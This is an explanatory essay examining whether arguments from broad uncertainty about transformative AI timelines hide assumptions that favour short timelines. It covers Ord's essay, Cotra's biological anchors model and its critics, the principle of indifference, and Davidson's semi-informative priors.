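# Hidden short-timeline assumptions in broad-uncertainty arguments about transformative AI

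## What is the broad-uncertainty argument, and what would count as a hidden assumption?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. People argue most about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A short timeline puts it within about ten years. Governments, funders and people choosing careers have reasons to want a date, but nobody knows when it will arrive.

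Some forecasters argue that if nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, an honest forecast has to spread its probability over many decades, and that a forecast this wide gives the next decade a substantial share. This is the broad-uncertainty argument, and much of its appeal is that it sounds modest. Critics reply that the next decade's share comes from forecasters' choices about what to measure, where to start the range and whom to believe, rather than from ignorance, and that forecasters mistakenly attribute it to humility.

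### Reading a forecast

A forecaster's probability distribution divides 100% among the possible arrival dates. The median is the date with half of the probability before it and half after. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, so a forecaster whose interval runs from 2030 to 2080 gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2080 or never.

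Many forecasts reach a date indirectly. The forecaster estimates how much compute the milestone requires, compute being the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, and then asks when developers will have that much. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model of 2020, which infers the requirement from quantities in biology, is the best-known example. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and the totals are so large that they talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP is three orders of magnitude. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the growth of the world's available compute at a tripling every year; at that pace one order of magnitude takes a little over two years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI at the human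 level across the board.)

A prior is the distribution a forecaster holds before counting the evidence in question. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, states the sceptic's prior: "Crazy things rarely happen." Priors matter a great deal when the evidence is only moderately strong. If one person gives transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and another gives it 30%, and both see a result that is ten times as likely if it arrives in that time as if it arrives later, the first should move to about 9% and the second to about 81%. If the result were a thousand times as likely, they would move to 91% and nearly 100%, and their starting points would hardly matter. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, expects that people will never agree on subtle questions of priors, and values science for building up enough evidence to overwhelm the difference.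 That had not happened for the date of transformative AI by July 2026, when Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence and found optimists and sceptics still divided because nothing had settled the matter.

### The argument in steps

The clearest recent statement is Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026 by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. With one step added that Ord does not state, the argument runs as follows:

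1. The evidence is too thin to pin down when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and have done so for years.
3. Most of those people hold wide distributions themselves.
4. So a reasonable person should hold a wide distribution.
5. A wide distribution gives the next decade a substantial share of the probability.
6. So a reasonable person gives the next decade a substantial share.

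The fifth step is the addition, and most of the trouble is there. Ord argues for the first four.

Forecasts do differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later that a data centre's worth of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone who holds a narrow forecast despite this spread must think it very unlikely that some equally capable and well-informed people see the matter more clearly. Many of these people also come from other fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

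Ord also bases his case for broad uncertainty on how wide experts' own forecasts are. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and a leading figure among those who expect AI soon. At the time of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. His single most likely year was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who comes to understand this forecast and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, which Ord thinks is a pretty good summary.

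Other forecasts in the essay are wider still. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, every 80% interval spans at least 50 years, and the pooled answers of thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 give intervals that stretch from years to centuries. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years and about a one-in-five chance within five years. These forecasts do not all concern the same milestone. Ord's is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and is already doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

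Ord does not use this to promote short timelines. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, and that people already working on AI safety may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. On his figures, a book that needs five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value, so it may well be worth writing. He also warns ministers against treating "nobody knows" as permission to pick whichever date suits them.

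The essay's account of Kokotajlo's views was out of date within weeks. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding at a leading AI company, from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, gave between 35% and 65% to expert-level AI before 2028. This weakens Ord's use of Kokotajlo as proof that even the boldest forecasters are deeply unsure about the next few years, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between experts.

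In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the coding milestone using a shared model, each with their own settings and adjustments. In the August figures, Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The intervals start within five months of one another but span about 3, 23 and 43 years. Since the three forecasters had the same model and much the same evidence, the width of a forecast depends partly on judgement as well as on how much anyone knows.

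### From wide to early

Does a wide distribution have to give the next decade a substantial share? The table takes nine invented forecasts and shows how much of each falls within ten years. In every one the ends of the 80% interval lie the same multiple below and above the median, so that a median of 12 years and a factor of 4 mean an interval from 3 years to 48. (The curve is a lognormal, the ordinary bell curve drawn on a scale of multiples.)

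| Median | Interval a factor of 2 each way | Factor of 4 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 74% | 65% |
| 12 years | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 7% | 19% |

Widening a forecast around the same median raises the probability of transformative AI within ten years if the median is more than ten years away, and lowers it if the median is sooner. Halstead's adjustment in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is an example of the second case. He judged the model's 70% probability of automated coding by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60%.

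Ord's forecast is in the middle row. A curve of this kind through his 10% at three years and 50% at twelve gives 21% at five years, which matches the one in five he states, and 43% at ten. Halving the factor from 4 to 2 would only lower that 43% to 37%, so nearly all of it comes from the median of twelve years rather than from the width. The median has to be based on something other than ignorance, and Ord's essay points to the forecasts of people who have studied the question. That is a respectable source, but it means the early share depends on trusting those people.

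The argument still works against one kind of opponent, someone who puts the median fifty years away and treats the next decade as safe. If that person is unsure by a factor of ten either way, as in the bottom row, they have to accept a 19% chance of transformative AI within the decade. The fifth step is therefore a good argument against a forecast of nearly zero, but weak support for any particular higher figure.

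### Three complaints and a test

Critics of such arguments often run three different complaints together, and the differences matter because each calls for its own reply.

An argument assumes its conclusion when nobody would accept its premises without already accepting the conclusion. For example, if a forecaster chooses experts because they expect AI soon, reporting that those experts expect AI soon is circular and gives no evidence that AI will come soon.

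An undefended premise is a less serious fault. For example, a forecaster might assume without giving a reason that the world's compute will keep tripling every year. The assumption could still be true, and a good reason supplied later would fix the argument.

The remaining complaint is sensitivity, meaning that the forecast changes a lot when the forecaster swaps one arbitrary choice for another. This can happen even when every assumption is stated. Lifland and colleagues write that people strongly disagree about how sharply the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete will bend upwards, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". That assumption isn't hidden, but it makes the forecast less precise, and a forecaster who admits the sensitivity ought to report a range.

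A hidden assumption is a choice that the conclusion depends on but that the author presents as neutral or leaves undefended. To find one, a reader can identify a choice, replace it with an equally defensible one, and check how much the near-term probability changes and whether the author openly argued for the original. If the probability barely changes, the choice is harmless, even if the author never mentioned it. A choice that changes the probability a lot is a weakness even when the author defended it, though in that case it isn't hidden.

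The test can be applied to an older forecast by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, written by a team of volunteers in 2022, critiqued the forecast. One of the forecast's sources was Cotra's biological anchors model, whose best guess for 2036 was 18%, with 2% under cautious settings and 45% under aggressive ones. Another source, built on a different kind of prior, gave 8%. The biological anchors result depends heavily on the model's settings, so they fail the test for sensitivity. They pass it for openness because Cotra published the whole range and called it potentially defensible.

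The critics had a smaller complaint about openness. They found Karnofsky's forecast reasonable but wanted him to explain how much weight he gave each source. Their own calculations contain a better example of a hidden assumption. When they combined three sources into a single curve, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 8% with a lognormal curve and 18% with a log-uniform one, which gives equal probability to equal multiples of time. The choice of curve, which most readers would consider a technicality, more than doubled the estimate. When they combined the same sources another way, both curves gave 19%.

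In Ord's argument, how to weight the experts is a choice of this kind. If one forecaster gives a 90% chance of transformative AI in the next decade and another gives 20%, weighting them equally produces 55%. Giving the first forecaster only a fifth of the weight lowers the result to 34%, even though the experts disagree as much as before. Ord argues openly for taking one's peers seriously, but he says much less about who counts as a peer or how much weight each should get, and the result depends on those decisions.

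The test's weak spot is the phrase "equally defensible". If any replacement assumption were allowed, a critic could push any forecast to 0% and an enthusiast could push it to 100%. A replacement therefore needs supporting reasons, and the same test must be applied to forecasts of late arrival. The sceptic's prior against extraordinary change qualifies as a replacement because a sensible person can hold it, but it should not be preferred without argument. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to it, concedes that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument.

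Critics of broad-uncertainty forecasts object to several such choices. They object to spreading the prior over amounts of compute instead of years, and to assuming that compute determines the arrival date. They also object to using trend curves whose shape forces an early arrival, counting fast scenarios as evidence because nobody has ruled them out, and defining milestones in ways that favor early dates. They add that many of the models come from people who already expected AI soon. Defenders of short timelines answer some of these objections directly and raise similar ones against forecasts of late arrival.

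## How does the biological anchors model turn uncertainty into dates?

Nobody can measure how much compute transformative AI needs before it exists, so Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, started from the human brain. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses estimates of how much computation went into producing a human brain to estimate how much compute a developer would need to train a single transformative model with 2020 methods. It then estimates when somebody could afford that much compute.

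### The compute required

The amount of computation needed to produce an adult brain depends on where one starts counting. Counting from birth, a brain that performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second has performed about 10^24 FLOP by age 32, or about 10^9 seconds. That is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised this estimate by a factor of about a thousand because AI systems need much more data than children do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for example, trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

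Counting from the first animals with neurons gives a much larger number. Cotra assumed that, over 10^16 seconds, about 10^21 creatures were alive at any one time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's performing 10^4 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

Most of her weight went to a method that starts from the adult brain's speed instead of its history. Suppose a transformative model has to run at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, meaning the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. If it resembles the neural networks of 2020, it will have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra estimated the total as follows:

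training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon × 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8

The last two terms give the number of examples. The horizon is how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, compares playing a slot machine, which pays out within a second, with starting a company, which might take ten years.

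Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, about 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour. These assumptions imply about 6.5 × 10^10 examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020.

Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible for transformative AI, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She illustrated why with a case in which a fixed share of training goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to skills with a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes, but if it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years and the training run needs about 150,000 times as much compute. Cotra split the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into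 short, medium and long bands, each covering a factor of a thousand, and used a log-uniform prior within each.

Her remaining anchor keeps the brain's speed and the longest horizons but takes its parameter count from the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

| Anchor | Median requirement in FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
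|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^27 because Cotra lowered the probability of small compute requirements. She reasoned that if AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP had been enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. So she gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

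Cotra's weights on the anchors are her own judgement, and she wrote that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, reads the combined anchors as giving non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

### From compute to years

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes them, the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute required about every two to three years, up to a limit ranging from a hundredfold for the lifetime anchor to a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor. Spending on the largest training run would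 reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it equaled 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

Most of the probability by 2036 comes from the short-horizon and lifetime anchors, as a rough calculation shows. By then the largest run would cost about $45 billion, and a dollar would buy about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, for a total of nearly 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the short-horizon requirement halves every three years, so the run would be equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is just above the short-horizon median, so a little more than half of that anchor's 20% weight counts by 2036, along with most of the lifetime anchor's 5%. Together they contribute about 14%, and the low ends of the genome and medium-horizon anchors add a few points.

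In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the model's published output as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. The volunteers who examined Karnofsky's forecast used 18% for 2036. Epoch AI lists 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, reaching 50% in 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, chiefly because effective compute had grown faster than Cotra assumed.

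### Five percent per order of magnitude

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report and disclosed that he is married to her, reduced the model to a simple calculation. Uncertainty about the horizon alone spreads the neural-network estimates over about the same range as the gap between the human-lifetime and evolution estimates. Both ranges span about 20 orders of magnitude of compute, and dividing 100% among them gives each about 5%. On Cotra's trends, the compute a developer can afford (counted in 2020 terms) rises tenfold roughly every two and a half years, so the chance of transformative AI is about 2% a year, or 20% over a decade.

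This is the simplest form of the broad-uncertainty argument. A forecaster needs no view about which anchor is right, only a range of compute requirements and a rate of compute growth. But greater uncertainty doesn't support short timelines in the way the argument suggests, because a wider range leaves less probability for each order of magnitude. Spreading the same probability over 30 orders of magnitude instead of 20 gives the decade about 13%, while spreading it over ten gives 40%.

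The starting point matters even more. A flat distribution over 20 orders of magnitude that starts at 10^27 FLOP, about what a billion-dollar training run would have amounted to in 2025 on Cotra's trends, gives a 21% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Starting the same-width range at 10^30 FLOP lowers the chance to 6%, though the forecaster is just as uncertain.

Cotra argued openly for the low starting point, though a reader may find her reasons weak. She called long horizons the "naive default", since evolution took generations to select for the ability to learn, and then gave several reasons why researchers might get by with shorter ones. For example, human feedback can stand in for a distant result, and a long piece of reasoning can be broken into short steps. The low starting point becomes a hidden assumption only when somebody repeats "5% per order of magnitude" as though it followed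 from ignorance.

Christiano thought the most plausible objection was that anyone could see existing AI systems were already close to transformative. The next most plausible, particularly against short-term figures of 20% or more, was that these systems clearly seemed unlikely to be close. Both objections rely on evidence from existing systems rather than on ignorance about what transformative AI requires.

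The biological anchors spreadsheet yields no date until somebody fills it in, and the 15% depends on the values Cotra chose. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which she released the work, described many of the inputs as poorly pinned down and asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media. One admirer argues in the comments that the model makes hardly any assumptions, because someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter higher requirements and a slower rate of improvement. This is true of the spreadsheet, but any forecast made with it still depends on the values entered.

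### Single guesses for the growth rates

Barnett objected that Cotra had been careful about uncertainty in only half of the model. The compute requirement was a distribution more than twenty orders of magnitude wide, but hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending were each a single guess, so the final forecast left out any uncertainty about them. He also thought the hardware guess was too optimistic. Prices had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were dated too early. He argued that correcting both problems would make the forecast wider and later.

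A commenter replied that adding uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones, so Barnett's point ought to raise the probability of transformative AI arriving by 2030. The commenter also suspected that specialised chips would make the price of AI compute fall faster than the price of compute in general.

Over the next decade, uncertainty about compute growth does little to favor either shorter or longer timelines. On Christiano's flat version, suppose affordable compute might grow by either 0.3 or 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, with equal probability. The chance of transformative AI within ten years is then either 15% or 25%, which averages 20%, the same as a single guess of 0.4 would give. Barnett's slower hardware trend leaves developers about half an order of magnitude short of Cotra's projection by 2036, which lowers the probability by around 3 percentage points.

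Alexander tried a larger set of changes. He gave the lifetime and evolution anchors more weight, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and hardware progress, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. This is some evidence that the model is robust, but several of his changes partly offset one another, and he reported the median, not the probability of transformative AI in the next ten years.

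The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole result depended on whether Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. With no further improvement in hardware, the model's probability of transformative AI this century was 34%. It rose to 52% if hardware improved about 900-fold, and to 78% if hardware improved about nine-million-fold.

Christiano pointed out that the step from 34% to 52% covers about three orders of magnitude, and the next step four. Some readers had thought the first step was only a sixfold improvement, which would be too small to justify the increase. The gains are 18 and 26 points, or roughly 6 per order of magnitude, which fits a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude. He added that physics limits hardware estimates at the high end and ordinary extrapolation limits them at the low end, and that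 forecasts for the next 10 or 20 years hardly change.

His reply rebuts the charge that the model behaves erratically. It is less effective against the concern about sensitivity, since a 44-point range for the century is wide. But the objection mainly affects late dates and hardly changes the share of probability on early ones.

### Averaging anchors that contradict one another

The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, questioned Cotra's use of a weighted average to combine anchors that contradict one another. He called this pragmatic and humble but thought it threw information away. If all the anchors are uncertain measurements of one quantity, then under probability theory the forecaster should multiply their probability distributions together, which favours values that are reasonably plausible under every anchor.

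Whether the anchors are averaged or multiplied greatly affects the probability given to low compute requirements. Suppose two anchors are centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, each a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Averaging them with equal weight puts 19% of the probability below 10^30. Multiplying them puts 2% there and moves the peak to between 10^34 and 10^35, where neither anchor peaks.

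Defenders replied that the anchors are rival accounts of how the first transformative AI will work, not measurements of the same thing, and that at most one of them can be right. If short horizons suffice, the long-horizon estimate is irrelevant, and multiplying the two distributions would favor values between them that are unlikely under either account. This reply seems right, because Cotra defined each weight as the probability that the account describes the true minimum.

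However, the result then depends entirely on the weights given to the anchors. Moving ten of the short-horizon anchor's twenty percentage points to the long-horizon anchor would lower the probability of transformative AI by 2036 by about five percentage points, a third of the total. Roodman preferred to find the least implausible way of reconciling the anchors. He suggested a single model with two levels of training, one for what an individual learns in a lifetime and one for the search over designs that evolution carried out and AI researchers now carry out.

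Jennifer Lin's review questioned whether the evolution anchor describes anything researchers could actually do. Cotra counted only the activity of neurons. According to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), Lin objected that rerunning evolution would also require a simulated environment, a space of possible designs to search, and simulated bodies to connect the designs to the environment. She expected the environment to add to the computation needed without being a technological obstacle. The space of designs is the more serious problem, because nobody knows how to specify one that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently.

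Ahuja and Schmidt also collected other people's corrections to the figure of 10^41 FLOP. One critic, who wanted to simulate the whole Earth down to its molecules, arrived at 10^60. Their own best guess, based on the energy Earth receives from the sun and how efficiently bodies turn energy into computation, was 2 × 10^40. These corrections have little effect on the estimate for 2036, since the evolution anchor has a tenth of the weight and lies ten orders of magnitude beyond anything affordable by then. They matter more to Christiano's shortcut, because spreading probability evenly from 10^24 to 10^60 would give each order of magnitude less than 3%.

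### Can a bound say anything about the next decade?

Karnofsky agreed with most of what critics said about the model and valued it anyway. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes that Cotra treated compute as the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't, and imagined a brute-force style of training that developers probably won't use. Climate scientists try to include every major influence on temperature and then give a best estimate. Cotra left out things that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of collecting the right training data. Karnofsky therefore used her model to rule out forecasts that would be hard to defend. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, rejected even this, on the ground that machines will use compute too differently from brains for the comparison to mean anything.)

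On Cotra's projections, developers could afford training runs by 2060 about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by that date at 50% and considered anything from 25% to 75% defensible. For 2100, when developers might be able to afford even as much computation as evolution used, he gave a probability of two-thirds and a defensible range from one-third to 90%. For 2036, he had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 50%.

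The model supports the first two of these judgements. If some amount of compute would very probably be enough, and developers will be able to afford it by 2060, then a forecaster who puts arrival by 2060 at 5% has to name an obstacle that will last four decades. But Barnett's hardware objection is stronger here than it was for the next decade. He noted that under Cotra's own conservative settings, developers don't get very close to evolution's total compute even by 2100.

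An upper limit on the requirement doesn't determine how early transformative AI might arrive, so it can't settle the figure for 2036. In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of arrival by 2060 at 50%. If that probability is spread evenly over the 39 years, the chance of arrival by 2036 is 19%. If the yearly probability starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance is only 7%. Both forecasts are consistent with the limit, but only the first meets his minimum of 10% for 2036.

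Karnofsky had other reasons for the floor. Cotra had described concrete scenarios in which affordable training runs would be enough, and some AI researchers told him that her giant runs were unnecessary. Profitable AI might also attract investment that speeds up progress. He admitted that this was "a set of 'coulds' and 'mights'". These are sensible reasons not to put the probability near zero, but they concern the low end of the compute requirement, where Cotra put 25% on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Someone who gave those anchors 5% could accept every bound Karnofsky set for 2060 and 2100 and still reject his floor for 2036. According to Epoch AI, Cotra herself thought the model overstated the probability of early arrival, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays.

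## Does it matter whether the prior is set over computing power or over years?

Christiano's shortcut gives each order of magnitude of compute about 5%, which puts about 20% on the next decade. Somebody just as ignorant could instead give each of the next hundred years 1%, which puts 10% on the next decade. Both spread their belief evenly, but the first estimate is twice the second.

### Even over what?

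Both forecasts follow the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another should give them equal probability. The rule works well for a die, because everyone agrees that there are six possibilities, but it can give conflicting answers for quantities that people can measure in more than one way.

Suppose a car took between one and two minutes to travel a mile, and we know nothing else about the trip. If we spread belief evenly over the time, there is a 50% chance that the trip took less than a minute and a half, which means the car averaged more than 40 miles an hour. If we instead spread belief evenly over the average speed, which must be between 30 and 60 miles an hour, there is a 67% chance that it was above 40.

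The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known version of this problem in 1889. It concerns a straight line drawn at random across a circle, from rim to rim, and the chance that the line is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. The chance is one third if "at random" means picking two points on the rim, one half if it means picking the line's distance from the centre, and one quarter if it means picking the line's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle.

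Some people have tried to rescue the principle of indifference by adding a requirement. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer to Bertrand's question shouldn't change when somebody moves or resizes the circle, and 1/2 is the only answer that meets this requirement. A similar argument supports the log-uniform prior, because its shape stays the same when a forecaster changes the unit of measurement. That is a decent reason to think in orders of magnitude, but it doesn't settle which quantity to treat that way. A forecaster could apply it to the waiting time itself. If the wait for transformative AI is somewhere between one year and a thousand, a log-uniform prior over the wait gives a 33% chance of arrival within ten years, while a uniform prior over the same range gives about 1%.

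### Turning compute into years

A prior over compute gives dates only when combined with a forecast of how fast compute will grow. Under a log-uniform prior, each year's probability is the number of orders of magnitude of compute that developers add that year, divided by the number in the prior's whole range.

A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that by the end of 2026 developers reach 10^29 FLOP of effective compute without producing transformative AI. (Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so an algorithm twice as efficient counts as twice the compute.) Suppose too that the probability is spread evenly over the 21 orders of magnitude from there to 10^50, the top of the range that Barnett took from the biological anchors. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, a recent rate from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it rises by 1.03 orders of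 magnitude annually. Each year then gets 4.9% of the probability, and the ten years after 2026 get 49%.

If effective compute grows at a constant exponential rate, a prior that is uniform over orders of magnitude of compute is also uniform over years. At the assumed rate, effective compute reaches 10^50 in 2047, so a forecaster whose prior was meant to express ignorance ends up certain that transformative AI will arrive within about twenty years. The forecaster can avoid this only by assigning some probability to compute requirements above 10^50.

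If growth drops to 1.4 times a year after the first four years, the fast years still get 4.9% each, but each slow year gets only 0.7%, and the probability for the decade falls to 24%. Compute doesn't reach the ceiling until about 2146. The decade's probability halves because the forecaster made a different guess about investment and algorithms, even though they are as ignorant about the requirement as before.

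An even prior over years is odd in the opposite way. If each year of the coming century gets 1%, then in the slowdown example each order of magnitude of compute gets about 1% while compute is growing fast and about 7% once growth slows. It is hard to see why the same increase in compute should be seven times as likely to suffice because developers took longer to afford it, unless the extra years of research also matter. They may well matter, and a forecaster who thinks so has a reason to count something other than compute.

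### Laplace's rule and the years since 1956

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to build a prior from time and effort. The report forecasts AGI, defined as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, and who had since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet succeeded. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

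He began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and gave every chance between 0 and 1 equal probability. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AGI the record is one of failures. If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. More generally:

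chance of success within the next k trials, after N failures = k / (N + k + 1)

For the 16 years to 2036, this is 16/81, or about 20%. The formula is nearly equal to the fraction of all trials up to the target date that haven't happened yet, so the result depends on what counts as a trial and when the counting starts.

Davidson thought the 20% was too high. With one-year trials, Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should accept. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts one month.

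By 2020 the length of a trial made little difference to the estimate. Trials of one month and of two years both give about 20% by 2036, because they divide up the same stretch of time. Changing what counts as a trial, or the start date, matters far more. Under Laplace's rule, Davidson got estimates from 14% to 71% depending on the definition of a trial. The 71% comes from counting each year of work by one researcher as a trial. It is so high because the field was growing so fast that most of the research up to 2036 was still to come. Starting the count in 1800 instead of 1956 lowers the estimate to 7%, and starting in 2000 raises it to 43%.

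His solution was to replace Laplace's opening 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, chosen by looking at how long comparable projects take. If the first trial has a 1 in M chance, then after n failures the next has a chance of 1 in (M + n). A first-trial probability of 1 in 300, his central choice, therefore works like adding 298 years of failure before 1956. It implies that a person in 1956 should have given even odds of AGI by 2255. (A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, but within the range he thought reasonable it moved his central result by less than a percentage point.)

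Davidson used four kinds of comparison to estimate the first-trial probability. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. This suggested a value between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a ceiling of 1 in 130. He also worried that the method would predict too many breakthroughs if applied to every technology scientists were pursuing, which suggested a ceiling of 1 in 100 or 1 in 300. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

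With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%, compared with 9% for 1 in 100 and 1.5% for 1 in 1,000. The start date now matters much less, since moving it to 2000 raises the central 4.2% only to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the figure to 0.2%. Davidson answered that a year in the Bronze Age shouldn't count as much as a year in the twentieth century. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the thousands of ancient trials shrank to between 139 and 220, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

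He finds that, within this framework, the failure to build AGI since 1956 is not strong evidence against its arriving soon. To put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, a forecaster must either bring in evidence that the framework leaves out or have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That expectation needs as much defence as any assumption behind an early date.

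### Years, researchers or compute

Counting trials in calendar years leaves out how much work people do each year, so Davidson also tried two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years devoted to AI so far. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as under calendar years. AI seemed to be growing at about 11% a year, so it went through trials faster than a typical field, and the central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. He says the choice of a typical growth rate is somewhat arbitrary. If he had used 8.6%, the estimate would have been 5%.

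The other kind of trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone had used to develop an AI system. Here are his estimates for 2036 under each definition:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest compute used | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

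(Some of the compute estimates already use a late start, and the compute row includes the log-uniform model as well.)

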